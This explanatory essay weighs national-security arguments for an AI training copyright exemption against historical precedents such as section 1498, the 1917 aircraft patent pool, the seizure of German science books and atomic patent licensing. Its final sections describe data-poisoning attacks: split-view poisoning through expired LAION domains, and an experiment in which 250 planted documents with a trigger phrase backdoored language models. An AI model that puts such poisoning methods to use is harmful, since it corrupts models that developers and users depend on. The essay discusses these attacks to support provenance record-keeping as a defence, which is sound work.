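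In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, the technology coalition behind one of the briefs in the Mosaic case, asked President Trump to order the Departments of Justice and Commerce to intervene, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). It proposed that they oppose large class actions and heavily compounded damages. The Department of Justice instead supported OpenAI on fair use. It addressed remedies in footnote 15, arguing that a few outputs that reproduce articles could not justify massive liability for training.

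The *Times* answered with the incentive argument. Its spokesman said that unpaid copying would undermine the human-created content that society depends on and AI "needs to function" (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*).

Even people who want OpenAI to win put little weight on the national security argument. Techdirt calls that part of the brief weak and unnecessary. Sag would be surprised if a court cited national security to justify its reading of the Copyright Act, though he thinks it could influence judges without their saying so.

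### Section 1498

US law already lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without the owner's consent. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the owner cannot stop this use or sue a contractor who acts for the government with its authorisation or consent. The owner can instead sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation".

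Congress created this remedy for patents in 1910. In 1918 it extended the remedy to contractors, after the Navy warned that manufacturers might refuse war orders for fear of patent suits. Congress added copyrights in 1960. For copyrights, compensation includes at least the minimum statutory damages, now normally $750 per work for owners who qualify.

The law also covers uses unrelated to defence. In 2003 the Postal Service issued a stamp showing Frank Gaylord's statues of soldiers at the Korean War memorial in Washington, without his permission. The government argued fair use and lost, and a court eventually awarded Gaylord about $685,000.

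In footnote 2 of its brief, the Department states that it does not contend that the government authorised or consented to any of the activities in the case, or that they were for the benefit of the United States in the sense of section 1498. If the government had authorised OpenAI's copying, any infringement claim would have been against the United States instead of the company. Rijo reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion, although many of those works might not qualify for separate awards.

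The footnote is consistent with the Department's view that AI helps national security in general, because "for the benefit of the United States" has a narrower meaning here. But the footnote does mean that the government accepts none of the cost of copying it considers important to national security.

### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

When the United States entered the First World War, it wanted thousands of aircraft, and two companies, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, controlled the basic patents. Wright-Martin was demanding a 5 per cent royalty from other manufacturers, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. In March 1917 Congress set aside $1 million to buy the patents or take them by condemnation, which requires paying the owner.

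The government did not have to use that power. In July the manufacturers formed an association whose members could use one another's patents. Members paid $200 for each aircraft, of which Wright-Martin received $135, Curtiss $40 and the association $25. Payments to each of the two companies would stop once it had received $2 million. The manufacturers later halved the fee and the limit.

Historians disagree about whether the patents had obstructed production. Ron Katznelson and John Howells argued in 2015 that the patents had not, and that the government used its position as almost the only buyer to push royalties down. If Katznelson and Howells are right, the emergency mainly lowered the price the government paid. The patent owners still received a payment for every aircraft.

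The pool covered civilian as well as military aircraft, and it lasted until a Department of Justice antitrust case ended it in 1975.

### German science books in the Second World War

The closest precedent in copyright is the Book Republication Program. In 1942 the government revived the Office of Alien Property Custodian, which seized enemy property in the United States. By June 1943 it had taken copyright interests in about 72,000 works and licensed reprints of more than 250 volumes of German science, according to the Office of Alien Property Custodian's *Annual Report for the Period March 11, 1942, to June 30, 1943*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Forty-Sixth Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1944) records that some of the owners were nationals of occupied countries rather than enemies.

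American publishers bid for six-month licences to print exact copies of German books. When a licence ran out, the right returned to the Custodian, who could license the book again. Prices fell by an average of 25 per cent, and some fell much further. NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018) gives the example of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry, which Springer had sold for $2,000 a set and American publishers sold for $400.

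Two economists measured how the cheaper books affected research. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, tracked citations to the reprinted books in chemistry and mathematics. They made two comparisons:

- They compared citations to the same book by authors writing in English, most of whom worked in the United States and could buy the reprint, with citations by authors writing in other languages.
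- They compared the German books with similar Swiss ones, which the Custodian could not license because Switzerland was neutral.

Combining the two comparisons, they found that the programme raised English-language citations by 67 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) gives the published estimate as 0.202 extra citations per book per year, which implies a rise from about 0.3 to about 0.5. The absolute numbers are small, but other evidence supports the result. Poorer libraries bought the reprints, scientists within 25 miles of a copy cited the books more than scientists farther away, and the number of patents drawing on the books rose by 15 per cent. A given price cut had a larger effect in mathematics, where researchers need little besides books and paper, than in chemistry, where they also need laboratories.

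This is some of the best evidence that weaker copyright can help later creators. It supports cheap access for researchers, as the EU's research exception does, but it gives less support to a general training exemption. Readers still paid about three quarters of the old price on average, and publishers paid for licences, so the study does not show what happens when the price is zero. NBER also notes that copyright's incentives probably matter relatively little in scientific publishing. The United States also had no reason to worry about whether German chemists would write their next books, whereas an American exemption affects American authors.

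The results also came too late to help much in the war. Library cards show that first loans of the reprinted books peaked around 1955.

The Custodian collected the royalties due on the seized copyrights. According to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*, a 1946 law called for the return of property to most classes of foreign nationals, but in 1948 Congress generally barred returns and compensation to German and Japanese owners. The Custodian had treated allied patent owners better than enemy owners from the start. Americans could use enemy patents without paying royalties, while owners from occupied countries were due reasonable royalties after the war.

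### Patents on atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, changed the patent system more drastically than any wartime measure. It bars patents on inventions useful solely for atomic weapons. The government revoked existing patents of this kind but owed their owners just compensation.

For civilian inventions, the 1954 Act let the Atomic Energy Commission declare that a patent of primary importance affected the public interest. Qualified companies could then obtain a licence even if the owner refused, but they had to pay a reasonable royalty. If the parties could not agree on the royalty, the Commission would set it with advice from a Patent Compensation Board. The Commission had to consider how useful, novel and important the invention was and how much of the research the government had funded. It could also consider what the owner had spent developing the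 invention, the patent equivalent of the first-copy cost.

Congress at first limited compulsory licensing to patents whose owners applied within five years of the Act. It extended the deadline several times, finally to 1979.

These rules show that a government can regard a technology as vital to national survival, let private companies use inventions without the owner's consent, and still require those companies to pay for the use. India's proposed licence for AI training works similarly, though India justifies it differently.

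### What owners received

| Measure | Who could use the right | Purpose | Duration | Who received payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1498 | The government and its authorised contractors | Government use | No end date | The owner |
| Aircraft patent pool | Manufacturers who joined | Building aircraft, at first mainly for war | 1917 to 1975 | Mainly Wright-Martin and Curtiss |
| Book Republication Program | Licensed American publishers | Reprinting German science books | Six months at a time | The Custodian |
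| Atomic Energy Act, weapons | The government and its contractors | Weapons | No end date | The owner of a revoked patent |
| Atomic Energy Act, civilian uses | Licensed companies | Developing atomic energy | Patents applied for before a deadline | The owner |
| General training exemption | Any developer | Any, including private commercial products | No end date | Nobody |

The contrast in duration gives supporters of payment a weaker argument than they might like, because Section 1498 and the weapons rule are permanent and the aircraft pool lasted 58 years. Private profit also does not fully distinguish the training exemption, because aircraft makers, publishers and energy companies all made money from the rights they used.

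An exemption for AI training would differ from the earlier measures in purpose and payment. Those measures covered government work, one industry or one class of books, but an exemption would apply equally to a model that writes romance novels and one that analyses intelligence reports. American law also gave owners some form of payment in every case except for enemy nationals during a war, so an unpaid exemption would give American novelists less than the owners of atomic patents received.

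If the government needed a model trained on books for intelligence work, it could authorise a contractor to build one under section 1498. If the contractor copied 500,000 eligible books without licences and the copying was not fair use, the minimum compensation would be $375 million, at $750 per book. Taxpayers would pay for the extra security they received, and the contractor could not rely on the same authorisation to sell a chatbot to the public.

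### Fair use as a limit on the author's right

Supporters of fair use can reply that the comparison with wartime measures is mistaken. Section 1498 compensates owners for infringement, but the Copyright Act states that fair use is "not an infringement". On this view, which Techdirt emphasises, the author's right does not cover fair use. A developer whose training is fair takes no property from the author, just as a critic who quotes a novel in a review takes none, so the government owes no compensation.

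This reply is legally sound if training is fair use, but it makes national security almost irrelevant. Whether an author's right extends to training then depends on copyright's purpose and the four fair use factors. Those factors do not include whether China is ahead, and in most cases they would lead to the same result if the United States had no rivals.

In a close case, a judge who counted national security among the public benefits could find a use fair that would otherwise infringe. The author would then lose an enforceable right because the country needed the work. That is much closer to what happened to the owners of aircraft and atomic patents, and the argument for paying them applies to the author too. The same would be true if the courts rejected fair use and Congress then passed an exemption to protect the country's lead in AI.

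Courts have little room to compromise, because a judge who finds a use fair cannot require payment for it. Congress could allow the copying but require payment, as it did for the use of patented inventions in atomic energy.

### Why security agencies want records of training data

The Department's brief does not cover how developers acquire their data, which is also a security question. In May 2025 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance titled *AI Data Security*. They advised organisations to use reliable sources and track data provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since.

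The agencies recommend a log of each dataset's origin and changes, cryptographically signed so that nobody can change it without detection. They also recommend hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. Changing even one letter of a file produces a different hash, so a developer who stores the hash when collecting a file can recalculate it before training to see whether anyone has altered the file.

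One reason for this advice is an attack called split-view poisoning. LAION's image collections, for example, consist of links. If a linked website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put different material at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. Researchers estimated in 2023 that an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million, or 0.01 per cent, for $60.

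Language models may need far fewer planted items. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document they planted contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a string of random words. They wanted the trained model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

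The attack was unreliable with 100 planted documents but worked on all four model sizes with 250, even though the largest model had trained on about twenty times as much data as the smallest. The planted text made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. A bigger dataset therefore did not dilute the attack, contrary to what researchers had often assumed. The experiment tested only a harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it does not show that 250 documents could make a commercial model leak secrets or write insecure code.

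Anyone, including a hostile government, could easily publish 250 web pages. A developer who learns of such an attack needs to find the planted documents, remove them before the next training run and work out which models have already trained on them, all of which is much harder without records.

### Whether an exemption discourages record-keeping

Licensing creates some of these records as a by-product. A contract with a publisher identifies the seller, the files and the date of delivery, and the developer has someone to ask if a file looks wrong. A shadow library offers none of this, because the people who upload books are usually anonymous. An unconditional exemption would remove one reason to deal with publishers, so developers would have fewer of these records.

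But the present legal uncertainty also discourages good records, because a detailed list of unlicensed books is useful evidence for authors suing the developer. Developers who no longer feared those lawsuits might keep better records. An exemption could therefore make record-keeping better or worse, and there seems to be no study of which effect is larger.

The conditions attached to an exemption probably matter more than the exemption itself. A developer who must show lawful access, as in Singapore, has to know where each work came from. An opt-out like the EU's requires developers to check whether rightsholders have reserved their rights, and a careful developer will record the result. If an exemption also covered pirated copies, copyright law would give developers no reason to record their sources.

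Copyright records and security records also differ in content. Copyright owners want to know whose work a developer used and on what terms, while a security team wants to know whether anyone has tampered with a file. Licensed data can still be unsafe. Reddit, for example, can license millions of posts written by strangers, some of whom may have meant to mislead a model.

Developers already have reason to guard against poisoning, since customers will not pay for a model that breaks when it reads a certain phrase. But customers and government agencies would bear some of the damage, so developers may spend less on prevention than the public would want. A government that exempts training on security grounds could require a signed log of sources in return. Showing the log only to security agencies would reduce the risk to trade secrets. Developers might still resist, because a court could order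 them to show it to copyright owners.
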